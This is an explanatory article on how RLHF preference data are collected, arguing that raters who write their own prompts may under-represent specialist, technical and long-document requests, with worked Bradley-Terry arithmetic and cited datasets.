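# The Expertise Ceiling in Preference Data Written by the Raters Themselves

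## How preference data are made, and who writes the prompts

Preference data are records of the choices people make between two or more answers to the same prompt. A prompt is a request, together with any document or earlier conversation attached to it. Developers of chat models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, collect large amounts of preference data for training because people can often say which answer they prefer even when nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good. The people who compare the answers are called raters. They may be volunteers or paid workers, and those hired through an online labour platform are called crowdworkers.

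In some preference datasets, the raters write the prompts themselves. They ask the model for something, read the answers and choose the one they prefer. Because they have to judge the answers, they have some reason to stay with familiar subjects. The expertise ceiling is the level of difficulty above which a rater cannot tell which answer is better, and so tends not to write prompts.

### From a choice to a trained model

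The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps.

The first produces a model that answers prompts. After its main training on internet text, a language model only continues the text it receives. In Lambert's example, a large Llama model received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this by further training the model on prompts paired with good answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning.

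The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, which differ because its output involves some chance. A rater reads both and picks one. The two answers and the record of the choice make up a preference pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instead had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In other interfaces, raters also report how strongly they prefer one answer, though developers often discard the strength and keep only the choice.

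Developers train a reward model on many such pairs. The reward model is a second language model, modified to output a single score for a prompt and an answer together. The score should be higher for the answer that raters would prefer.

In the last step, developers train the chat model using those scores. The chat model answers a long list of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Raters don't have to read these answers. What they knew and what they missed affect the chat model through the reward model's scores.

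Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took 137,000 of the practice prompts for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from the comparison data. They had a language model write another 369,000 from about ten human-written examples at a time. When prompts are gathered this way, a subject that raters never ask about is likely to be scarce in the practice stage too.

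Developers of commercial models repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on each new version of the model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes 14 weekly batches of preference data, totaling more than a million comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

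P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, then r_A - r_B = 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the probability.

In training, the developers start from the raters' choices and use the formula to look for scores that would have made those choices likely. For each pair, the reward model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. When A scores one point higher than B, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to lower the average loss.

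When raters cannot tell two answers apart and choose at random, each answer is chosen half the time. A one-point gap between the reward model's scores then gives an average loss of 0.81, while a gap of zero gives 0.69, the lowest possible. Training on random choices therefore pushes the reward model toward equal scores, even if one answer is right and the other dangerous.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. He also gives the intuition that makes the method attractive, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. How true this is depends a good deal on the prompt.

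### A dinner and an antibiotic

An everyday prompt might be "Give me a dinner for two with chickpeas, spinach and a lemon, ready in half an hour." One answer is a quick stew with tinned chickpeas. The other uses dried chickpeas that soak overnight. A rater who has never cooked can still read the word "overnight" and choose correctly.

A specialist prompt might be, "My father takes a blood thinner and his dentist has prescribed an antibiotic. Can he take both, or should the dose change?" Suppose one answer says he can safely take both and the other recommends a blood test within days. Both are fluent and sound careful. A pharmacist would know which to trust, or would first ask for the names of the drugs. Most other people would have to look it up, and a rater with a queue of comparisons may not take the time.

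In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers marked errors in model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They could easily spot a refusal to answer, but checking facts took significantly more effort. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and found that the raters often preferred answers with broken web links. A broken link takes one click to detect, which is less work than checking whether two drugs interact.

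This bears on the first half of the definition of the expertise ceiling, which is about what raters can judge. The second half, about what they choose to write, does not automatically follow. A rater with a sick father might well ask about antibiotics and then pick an answer despite being unable to judge it. Whether raters keep to topics they can judge is an empirical question.

A rater's ceiling also varies with the subject and the answers being compared. A pharmacist's is high for drugs and may be low for tax law. A crude error is easy to catch, while a small one in an otherwise excellent reply may get past nearly everyone. In Meta's data for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically as the models improved. Meta explains this as raters choosing between two equally good answers, which is probably true of many pairs. But a rater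 who cannot see a real difference would give the same rating, and the ratings alone do not separate the two cases.

### The author as judge, and the outsider as judge

A rater-written prompt is written by the same person who judges the replies to it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early interface for this from the AI company Anthropic. A person asks for help with any task that involves text, sees two replies and picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, and the person writes a new message and compares two new replies. Anthropic gathered its 2022 data this way, and so did Meta for Llama 2. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that it told raters to "first write a prompt".

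A collected user prompt is one that somebody sent to a model for their own purposes, with another person later judging the responses. OpenAI drew most of the prompts for its InstructGPT models from customers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly released NVIDIA dataset, uses prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The final label is the average of the three scores closest to one another.

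People who judge responses to their own prompts have two advantages that an outside judge lacks. They chose the subject, and they know what the request was for, such as whether "a short summary" meant two lines or a page, or whether the cook hates spinach. The raters who worked for Ouyang and colleagues had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, though they could skip it if the task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledge that the raters' guesses could differ from what the user meant.

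Guessing of this kind is hard work. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, people who could read code compared answers from another user's standpoint. They called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming the longest answers and relying on rules of thumb. They struggled most with prompts full of one user's particular requirements, and many real requests are like this. The researchers kept the exercise small because it was so demanding, so it is better evidence of how hard outside judges find the work than of how often they are wrong.

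Raters who write their own prompts may, however, favour the reply that flatters them or agrees with what they already believe, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Lambert lists as an open question, prompted by the AI researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes the prompt should judge the answers at all. Letting them judge is practical because someone has to continue the conversation at once, and collecting long exchanges becomes close to unworkable if the writer cannot choose between the replies.

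A single dataset can also combine the two arrangements. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries first gave their preferences on prompts that the researchers supplied, then wrote their own and judged the answers to those. The instructions asked them to talk about something connected with their values and to rely only on personal opinion. The expertise ceiling matters when an answer can be wrong in a way the rater does not notice, so it hardly applies to such subjects, where each rater is the authority on the right choice.

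Here is how the dinner and the antibiotic might fare under each arrangement, with a rater who has no medical training.

| | The author judges | An outsider judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner recipe | Knows the kitchen and the tastes of the people eating, and can choose well | Can see which recipe fits the half hour, but has to guess at tastes |
| Blood thinner and antibiotic | May never write the prompt, in which case the dataset holds no comparison | Has to compare the answers without knowing the patient or the pharmacology |

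The antibiotic question causes trouble whether prompt authors or outsiders judge the answers. When authors judge, the comparison may not exist, and the reward model has to score answers about drug interactions using what it learned from recipes and cover letters. When outsiders judge, the comparison exists, but its label may be little better than chance. A developer can detect such labels by giving the same pair to several raters and measuring inter-rater agreement (how often they choose the same answer), but can't run this check on a prompt that no rater wrote.

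It is hard for outsiders to tell how much any of this affects the newest models. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that includes training on tasks whose results software can check, such as mathematics, and developers also use AI systems as judges in place of people. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public, though the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds that much of the remaining demand for human work is for writing prompts, since the prompts determine which topics a model trains on.

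If raters avoid writing prompts whose answers they cannot judge, the data will contain few such prompts. This gap would matter little if users seldom sent such requests, or if a reward model trained only on easy comparisons could still pick the better answer to a hard question.

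## Why raters write prompts they can judge

A preference dataset may lack a question about blood thinners and antibiotics for several reasons. The raters may never think of it, or they may think of it but choose something quicker to write about or easier to check. If a rater does ask it, the developers may delete the comparison because the rater could not choose between the answers.

Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness dataset is a good case for following a prompt through these points, because Bai and colleagues described in detail how they instructed and paid the workers and which comparisons they discarded. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse reply in each pair.

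### What comes to mind

Bai and colleagues let workers ask the model to carry out a task, answer a question or discuss "any topic of interest". People given such a free choice of subject are likely to draw on their own lives.

An Anthropic researcher asked the model about a real engineering problem. Some programs running under Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, were ignoring the signal to shut down. The model suggested that Kubernetes was failing to pass the signal on. The researcher objected that, according to the documentation, Kubernetes sends it every time. A rater who has never managed a server would be unlikely to think of the question, let alone the objection.

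Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations between a person and an assistant, writing both sides. The researchers thought that many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" that models easily do well on. One writer wanted the spelling corrected in a paragraph about buying milk and bananas, and another wanted to know all about fracking. The researchers doubted that many of these conversations would be of much practical use to anyone. The writers probably wrote such prompts because they had no problem of their own to solve. They presumably didn't lack skill with words, since they had a record of successful work.

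The range of subjects also depended on very few people. Early on, roughly 20 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic later relied on a select group of around 30, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, a platform for freelancers. The helpfulness data grew to about 118,000 comparisons, or about 30,000 conversations at four comparisons each. If the select group wrote most of these conversations, each member had to think of a subject many hundreds of times.

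In Anthropic's survey of its workers, only 12 of 115 general workers and 4 of 28 select workers reported a graduate or professional degree. Degrees are a rough measure of expertise, since an electrician can be an expert in wiring without one, and the published results do not include occupations. But the four select workers with such degrees cannot cover medicine, law, accounting and the various kinds of engineering.

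### What the instructions and the pay encouraged

Bai and colleagues chose conversation as the format because they thought tasks for human feedback should be "as intuitive and familiar as possible", and because conversation can accommodate almost any task involving text. Neither the expanded instructions they excerpted nor their later list of suggestions contains a rule about keeping to familiar subjects.

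Other projects gave their raters similar freedom or asked them for challenging prompts. People using the early interface that Askell and colleagues describe could include documents and code in their requests. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a study of how preferences differ between people and cultures, participants held some conversations on any subject and others on something important to them or on a controversial issue. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer project whose guidelines called for "a diverse and challenging set of inputs".

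These developers did not tell raters to keep to what they know, but they may have encouraged it. Anthropic's expanded instructions asked workers to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward the model for a falsehood. The easiest way to do this is to ask about something you already know. The worked examples concerned introducing a new dog to a cat and the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Most of the bad replies had faults that an alert reader could catch without special knowledge, such as an exact fare that the assistant had no basis for, or its claim to have a son named Cody who was good with animals.

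Anthropic also wanted the model to be humbler about important or sensitive questions and to recommend expert advice. A worker judging answers to the antibiotic question could follow this preference by choosing whichever one recommended calling a pharmacist, without learning whether the drugs interact.

Midway through the project, Anthropic sent its select workers a list of things to try. Several of these produce results that are easy to check by eye, such as a summary in exactly two bullet points. But Anthropic also suggested pasting in a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and asking questions about it. Without that suggestion, the data would probably contain fewer long documents.

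The evidence that instructions change what workers write is stronger than the evidence that instructions make them write about familiar things. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), researchers paid crowdworkers to draw unacceptable replies from chatbots. When the researchers advised them to ask open questions on sensitive topics instead of swearing, the workers wrote fewer unacceptable messages and got more unacceptable replies. Topics also differed between Anthropic's two tasks. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) used software to group the conversations by topic and found cooking, history and holidays in the helpful portion, but digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the red-team portion. Some of the difference may come from who did each task, since Anthropic gave its general workers mainly red-team tasks.

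Pay is the other obvious influence. MTurk workers received a fixed amount per task, while Anthropic could pay Upwork workers by the hour. The two halves of the select group were similar in size, but the MTurk half produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to MTurk workers choosing to do more work and partly to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations.

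To see how strong this pressure could be, suppose a task pays $2 and a conversation about chickpeas takes five minutes, so the worker earns $24 an hour. If looking up two drugs stretches the conversation to twenty minutes, the rate falls to $6. Anthropic raised its rates for tasks that took longer, for example when a slower model was answering, which would have reduced the pressure if the increase also covered time spent checking.

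Research on crowdwork supports the point about speed. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) warns that workers try to maximize their income by finishing tasks as quickly as possible. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) includes a checklist for task designers that warns that payment schemes can bias how workers judge items. Neither warning covers which subjects workers choose to write about. A worker in a hurry could ask a short question about drug interactions and pick an answer at random. Per-task pay therefore explains short, simple prompts better than it explains prompts the worker can judge.

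### What quality control rewards

Developers often check raters' work by measuring inter-rater agreement, or by comparing each rater's answers on a small set of items with their own careful judgments. Both methods require several people to see the same item, which is awkward when every rater is holding a different conversation.

Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations. Choosing between replies got harder as the conversations grew more sophisticated, and crowdworkers who frequently discussed difficult topics "would often get lower agreement scores". For example, a pharmacist working as a rater might ask about blood thinners and correctly choose the reply with the warning. If her reviewer knows nothing about drugs and prefers the reassuring reply, her score drops. If her future work depended on that score, she would have a reason to ask about easier topics, such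 as dinner.

Bai and colleagues decided that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation, so they picked Anthropic's select workers mainly by reading their writing for sophistication and variety. They also discouraged repetition. This should have encouraged harder prompts. The low agreement scores are a good reason to worry about developers who do reward agreement, but they don't explain what is missing from Anthropic's own data.

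Anthropic's method had a different weakness. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge the replies better. But when the researchers later compared workers' performance as reviewers with their own spot-checks of the workers' conversations, the two measures agreed poorly. It may take a maritime lawyer to tell whether a worker chose the right reply in a conversation about maritime law, even though anyone can see that the conversation sounds sophisticated.

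### What the filters delete

Workers recorded each choice on a row of buttons, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. According to Bai and colleagues, workers were told to use the buttons toward the middle if both replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference, which removed the cases in which a worker was unsure.

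Deleting comparisons rated near the middle of the scale removes noise from guesses, but the deleted comparisons are unlikely to be a random sample. A rater who cooks will often have a firm view about two recipes, but has good reason to click near the middle when shown two plausible answers about an antibiotic's interactions with other drugs. Deleting that rating leaves the dataset with no comparison for the antibiotic prompt, even though someone wrote it.

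The loss is not always complete, because workers continued the conversation after each choice, so the antibiotic question can survive as the opening of a longer prompt. But the judgment of the first two answers is lost, and it may be the one that mattered. The filter also doesn't remove judgments from raters who are confident but wrong.

Developers use other filters with similar effects. For Llama 3, a later family of models, Meta removed pairs of similar answers before training its reward model. Two answers about a blood thinner might match word for word except for the dose. A developer that measures similarity by wording will delete that pair, and one that relies on raters' impressions will delete it whenever the raters don't see that the dose matters.

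A developer with several raters per pair may also drop the pairs the raters disagree on most. Some of these disagreements come from vague prompts or taste, but others arise because one rater knows something the rest don't. If four raters choose a reassuring answer and a pharmacist chooses one with a warning, the developer would need another pharmacist to distinguish that choice from a careless one. Whether the developer keeps the majority's choice or deletes the pair, the data loses what the pharmacist knew.

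### An invented example

The effects of writing and filtering multiply. Let d be a kind of request's share of real demand, w the chance that raters write it, and s the share of those prompts that survive the filters. Then

share of the dataset = (d × w × s) / (the sum of d × w × s over all kinds)

The numbers below are invented. They start from 1,000 requests that real users would like to make.

| Kind of request | Real demand | Chance that raters write it | Requests written | Share surviving the filters | Requests kept | Share of the dataset |
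|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 600 | 0.9 | 540 | 0.8 | 432 | 91% |
| Technical | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.6 | 36 | 8% |
| Long-document | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 1% |

Technical requests fall from 30% of demand to 8% of the dataset, and long-document requests from 10% to 1%.

With these numbers, most of the change in the mix of prompts happens before any filter operates. The prompts raters write are 89% everyday, 10% technical and 2% long-document (figures are rounded). If raters were equally likely to write every kind of request and only the filters differed, the dataset would be about 68% everyday, 25% technical and 7% long-document. Removing all the filters would raise the technical share from 8% to 10%, while doubling the chance that raters write technical prompts, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise it to 14%.

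This ordering depends on the numbers chosen, and much harsher filters could reverse it. Bai and colleagues do not break down their discarded comparisons by subject, so we can't tell from their paper which effect was larger for Anthropic. The formula shows that collecting more data of the same kind won't help, because ten times as many prompts from the same raters, with the same habits and filters, would have the same proportions.

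### Raters who ask about things they cannot judge

Much of this argument depends on raters wanting to be able to judge the answers to their own questions. But some evidence from Anthropic suggests that people are willing to ask about things they know little about.

One writer asked about fracking and admitted in the prompt to not being sure how it worked. The same writer then wrote the assistant's reply, which claimed that 16% of all fracking set-ups had led to oil spills and other accidents. Bai and colleagues thought this statistic was arguably misleading. Another writer asked about the origin of the word "gaol", and the model's reply contained subtle mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would struggle to detect without a reference book. Anyone might think of either question, but few people could check the answers. These writers were composing sample conversations and did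 not have to choose between replies, so they had less reason than a rater to be careful. Still, a question can be common, and even easy for the model, when the person asking it lacks the expertise to judge the answer.

The raters did not always check what they could have. They often chose replies with dead links, even though Anthropic's expanded instructions told them to treat any link with great suspicion. Failures like this come from a lack of time or interest, and they can occur even on subjects the raters know well.

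Raters also faced little penalty for choosing badly. Anthropic banned a small number of people for very low-quality data, but it didn't filter workers by how accurate their choices were. A rater who asked about tax law and guessed would have looked much like one who knew the answer.

Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of about 320 pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups had chosen at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. Suppose the researchers and the workers had a shared reason for their choice on a fraction f of the pairs, and matched by luck on half of the rest. Then f + (1 - f)/2 = 0.63, so f = 0.26. On this very simple model, they shared a reason on only about a quarter of the pairs.

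The workers were not necessarily wrong about the pairs where the researchers disagreed with them. They knew what they had wanted from the model, which the researchers did not, and many of the pairs may have differed only in style. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually poor, and it came from data that included the red-team comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report agreement of about 73%, but they measured how often OpenAI's raters agreed with one another, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, 63% agreement is too low to support the idea that people can be trusted to judge an answer because they wrote the question.

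Experience may also change what raters ask. Bai and colleagues suggested, but did not measure, that workers who had done the task many times might have drifted toward more esoteric conversations because Anthropic discouraged repetition. This is plausible, since people who had to think of hundreds of conversations would probably have run out of everyday topics. Experience could make workers better at judging answers or just bolder in what they ask, but only better judging would improve the labels.

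### Why the tendency remains an inference

None of these projects ran an experiment that isolates raters' tendency to write prompts they can judge. The case for it rests on how the task works and on the subjects in the data. Those subjects are weak evidence by themselves, because a dataset full of recipes could come from raters who avoid what they can't judge or from raters who happened to want recipes.

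Unlike Anthropic, Kilcher and colleagues separated writing prompts from ranking replies in OpenAssistant, so volunteers could ask something without having to judge the answers. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project used a lottery to decide which ones to continue. But OpenAssistant also differed from Anthropic's project in its guidelines, its languages and its workforce, which consisted of unpaid volunteers from a community interested in machine learning, and any of these could explain a difference in how difficult the prompts were.

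A proper test would randomly assign raters to two groups with the same pay and instructions. One group would judge the answers to its own prompts, while the other would know in advance that someone else would judge the answers. Specialists would then rate how hard the prompts were and test whether each prompt writer could have picked the better answer. The researchers would also have to track which raters stay. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, workers who came back for more tasks drew unacceptable replies at a higher rate than those who did only one, so its researchers separated the effect of who returned from the effect of practice.

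If the second group asked many more questions about drug interactions, having to judge the responses would be a cause of the shortage. If both groups asked about them equally rarely, the shortage would have to come from something else, such as what people can think of or have time for, and having someone else judge would do little to fix it.

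## Which requests are missing from rater-written data

Finding the gaps in a preference dataset requires knowing what people ask models in ordinary use and how often raters ask the same things. Developers publish little about either. *Decoding Alignment* found no information on how Anthropic selected prompts after the 2022 paper. The public records of ordinary use come mostly from free services, whose users may not be typical.

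The available figures indicate a clear shortage of long documents in rater-written data. They don't establish whether raters ask too few coding questions. For medicine and law, they cover what professionals ask but not how often raters ask the same kinds of questions.

### Short prompts are not always easy

The figure developers publish most often is the average prompt length in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. The lengths below come from Meta's tables for Llama 2, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and a comparison in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT. Each length appears to cover single messages, without the earlier conversation. Llama 3 splits text into tokens a little differently, so its figure isn't exactly comparable.

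| Dataset | Where the prompts came from | Average tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | Raters | 15.7 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | Raters | 17.7 |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | Raters | 31.4 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33.4 |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | Raters | 44.5 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations that users shared | 94.5 |
| Stanford SHP | Posts on online forums | 199.5 |
| StackExchange | Questions on online forums | 200.1 |
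| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 295.6 |
| OpenAI Summarize | Texts to summarize | 336.0 |

Raters wrote some of the shortest prompts. Anthropic's prompts average 17.7 tokens, or about 13 words, which is shorter than the 17-word request for a chickpea dinner.

Averages exaggerate the difference between raters and users, though, because a few very long prompts can raise them greatly. *PromptPrint* (2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users and found a median of 98 characters, or fewer than 20 words. *CASTILLO* (2025) found that half of ShareGPT prompts had about 65 tokens or fewer, while the longest had 161,306. The typical user, like the typical rater, writes a sentence or two. Length also depends on the setting. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat prompts were on average about ten times as long as those on a site for comparing models that search the web.

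A prompt's length does not measure its difficulty either. The question about the blood thinner and the antibiotic has 22 words, or about 29 tokens, slightly fewer than the average prompt in Meta's data for Llama 2. A request to correct the spelling in a ten-page letter is much longer but much easier to judge.

Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in weekly batches, asking raters for relatively simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. Average prompt length was 25 tokens in the first batch and 32 in the last, with no steady rise in between. But the reward-model scores of the answers fell over time, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder.

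LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) does not consider length. LMSYS, which ran a site where the public voted between two models' answers, had a language model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, including domain knowledge, technical accuracy and complexity.

### Technical work

General English made up 82.0% of the raters' comparisons for Llama 3, coding 6.9%, reasoning and tool use 5.9%, and other languages 5.2%.

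A coding share of 6.9% may not be far from actual demand. Zhao and colleagues used software to classify 1,000 WildChat conversations and found that 6.7% of the opening prompts in English were about coding. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a higher share, 12.4%, with another 4.0% for reasoning. Scale AI collected those prompts from a chat application that lets its contributors use leading models for free.

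Neither group is a good sample of everyone who uses chatbots. WildChat's users could remain anonymous, and 62% of the prompts in the sample asked for creative writing or similar help. Llama 3's raters asked about code as often as users did according to the WildChat figure, but about half as often according to Scale's.

The 6.9% reflects Meta's decisions as much as the raters' habits. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 to specialize in code and used it to collect better coding annotations. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where it lagged. A developer that notices a gap can ask raters to fill it if some of them have the skill.

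The share of coding prompts doesn't measure how advanced the questions were. Requests to write a short Python loop and to find out why Kubernetes is ignoring a shutdown signal both count as coding. The average coding prompt had 114 tokens, about three times as many as the average general English prompt, but pasted code adds length whether the problem is hard or easy.

Meta's account of its supervised fine-tuning data gives indirect evidence about harder requests. Meta generated millions of coding examples with models, partly because this method was "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators". In mathematics, it found that valid prompts became scarcer as questions grew more complex. It listed mathematical skills and asked people to write prompts for those where the model did poorly. A rater who cannot write a good topology question for fine-tuning data is unlikely to write one for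 preference data.

One of Meta's filters also removed difficult requests. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score coding examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. The model then did worse on benchmarks, primarily because the filter had disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts. Meta revised the answers to the hardest ones until they passed. This doesn't measure what happens when raters are unsure, because a model did the scoring and the data were for fine-tuning. But the result makes it more plausible that a filter meant to improve quality can change the mix of prompts.

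### The volunteers behind OpenAssistant

A different group of people would leave out different requests. OpenAssistant's more than 13,500 volunteers came largely from the open-source machine-learning community. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, though their education and knowledge of AI varied a good deal. The project recruited respondents on its Discord server, so the survey probably overrepresents the most involved volunteers.

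Kilcher and colleagues encouraged the volunteers to ask questions they might take to a search engine or a specialist, and to make requests that needed specialist knowledge. Software sorted the English messages into 33 topics, ranging from cooking and music to biology and quantum physics. Words such as "code", "server" and "script" were prominent in several of these topics.

This range is wider than one would expect if people asked only about everyday life. But the messages included replies as well as prompts, and the researchers did not publish each topic's share, so the list doesn't show how often anyone asked about quantum physics or whether the volunteers who did could judge the answer. Under the guidelines, volunteers were not supposed to rate a reply if they were unsure whether it was accurate, so some difficult questions may have received fewer ratings.

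Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data will inevitably reflect the contributors' interests, especially those of the few who contributed most. A group of young men who follow machine learning will presumably ask more about programming, and less about pensions or menopause, than the public would. The researchers suggest starting some conversations from a random Wikipedia page. That would widen the range of subjects, but a volunteer given a page about maritime law would still have to think of a sensible question about it.

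### What doctors, lawyers and engineers ask

Meta's figures have no category for medicine or law. "General English" includes questions of knowledge, so a question about a drug interaction would presumably be counted there with one about a film star. The best evidence of what is missing comes from what professionals ask when they use a model for their own purposes.

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, analyzed 583,043 opening prompts from the company's chat application between October 2024 and September 2025. A language model assigned the latest job title on each user's resume to one of 12 professions.

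Professionals in different fields asked about different subjects and also wanted different kinds of help. Software engineers wanted to solve a problem in 71% of their prompts. People in law and policy asked for help with writing in 32% of their prompts and for information in 29%. Refining a text was the most common of their writing tasks, at 38%. A dataset with many legal questions could therefore still include very few requests to revise a contract.

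Legal professionals' prompts about law were high-difficulty 50.7% of the time, and medical professionals' prompts about medicine 61.2% of the time. Experts in every profession sent harder prompts than other people on the same subjects, but the difference was smaller in software, possibly because many people without a programming job write code.

Gu and colleagues also grouped the prompts into narrower topics and calculated what share came from professionals in the field.

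| Topic | Share from professionals | Average for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Treating severe psychiatric and behavioural disorders | 24.2% | 11.0% |
| Surgery, from planning to recovery | 23.8% | 11.0% |
| Exercise and fitness | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| Sleep and fatigue | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Writing pleadings, motions and briefs | 16.6% | 3.7% |
| Writing commercial agreements | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Citizenship, visas and border control | 1.5% | 3.7% |
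| Managing containers and Kubernetes clusters | 50.0% | 30.4% |
| Microcontrollers and hardware drivers | 21.8% | 30.4% |

A rater without medical training could easily think to ask about poor sleep, but would be less likely to think of asking about planning an operation or managing patient records. The people who do this work ask about it disproportionately often. The software figures need more careful interpretation because hardware questions count as something non-experts ask, probably because Scale's scheme classes electronics engineers as a different profession.

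The table also suggests that people don't always avoid subjects they can't judge. About 83% of the prompts about pleadings, motions and briefs came from people outside the legal professions, and about three-quarters of the questions on severe psychiatric disorders came from people outside medicine. Some of these people may be students or have an old job title on their resume, but others presumably asked because they had a court date or a sick relative. They needed an answer whether or not they could check it, and a rater writing prompts for pay has no such need.

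Scale sells data from experts to AI developers, so it benefits if developers believe that professionals use models differently. A language model assigned the difficulty labels, and it may have rated a lawyer's request as harder than a client's plainly worded version of the same request because of the vocabulary. The percentages would be more convincing if specialists had rated a sample without knowing who wrote each prompt.

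### Whether experts prefer different answers

Professionals might write different prompts and still choose the same answers as everyone else. Gu and colleagues tested this on 108,176 prompts, each written by a user who then voted between two models' replies.

They fitted a statistical model that predicted the votes from the two models and the style of their replies, then added the user's profession. To measure the improvement, they used a likelihood ratio:

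LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with profession - log-likelihood without profession)

The log-likelihood is higher when the model gives the actual votes a higher probability. Adding profession meant estimating 209 more numbers, or 209 degrees of freedom (df). If profession made no difference, LR would usually be near 209, give or take about 20. It was 392.62, and 304.65 with the topic of the prompt held fixed. Chance alone would produce a value as high as either of these less than once in a thousand tries.

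In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers also favoured the Claude 4.5 models more than other people did.

So profession affects which model people prefer, even within a broad topic. This is weaker evidence for an expertise ceiling than it sounds, because the topics were broad enough that a surgeon and a runner with a sore knee could both be asking about health. If one model is better at the surgeon's questions and another at the runner's, the two could prefer different models without disagreeing about any single answer. The test also used so many votes that it could detect a small effect, and it can't establish which group judged better, which would require experts and non-experts to judge the same pairs of answers.

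### Long documents

A rater who has all the necessary knowledge can still struggle to judge a response about a long document. Suppose a tenant attaches a 60-page lease. If she asks when the rent is next due for review, a rater can search for the date in a minute. If she asks for a summary, the rater doesn't need to be a lawyer but has to read the whole lease to notice what the summary leaves out. If she asks whether she can still end the lease early after paying late, the answer may depend on two pages that only a lawyer can interpret.

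More time, which a developer can pay for, would solve the problem with the summary but would do little to help with the question about ending the lease.

Meta's preference data for Llama 3 have no category for long documents. Its supervised fine-tuning data do, but that category makes up only 0.11% of the examples. The long-document examples average 37,395 tokens of context (everything before the final response), or about 28,000 words at 0.75 words per token. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need nearly two hours to read that much before comparing any answers.

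The invented worker from earlier earned $2 for a five-minute conversation about chickpeas, or $24 an hour. Reading the document first would cut that hourly rate to about $1. To keep it at $24, the developer would have to pay about $49 for one comparison.

Meta found human annotation of such examples "largely impractical" because reading them was tedious and slow, so it relied mainly on examples written by models. But the annotator may not be the person who brought the document, and a tenant who read her lease last week can judge a summary of it much faster than a stranger can.

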